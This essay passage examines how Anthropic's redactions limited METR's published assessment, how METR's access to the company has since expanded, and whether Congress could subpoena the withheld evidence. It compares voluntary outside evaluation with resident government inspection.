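Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR as acknowledging that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

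Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. That reason is fairly strong in this case, because a description of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help competitors do the same, which would increase the risk that METR was studying. But it is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, not from a government official bound by secrecy rules like a bank examiner's.

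The terms of METR's access have improved. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, but the three METR researchers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Five days before the review was published, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can still require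 them to redact some sensitive findings.

This looks a little like resident inspection, and METR's staff may understand the work better than a government inspector would. But Anthropic chose METR, can refuse it particular documents and could end the arrangement. METR can't fine the company or stop a training run. A developer with something to hide would be least likely to invite outside evaluators, so voluntary evaluation provides the most information about companies that are already fairly open.

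Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A congressional committee can investigate to decide whether a new law is needed, so it wouldn't first have to show that an existing AI law covered the company. It would also know roughly what to ask for, because METR has published a list of the evidence it could not discuss. No such list exists for a company that has never let an evaluator in. The committee could read Anthropic's evidence in private, although the company might reasonably worry that some of it would leak.
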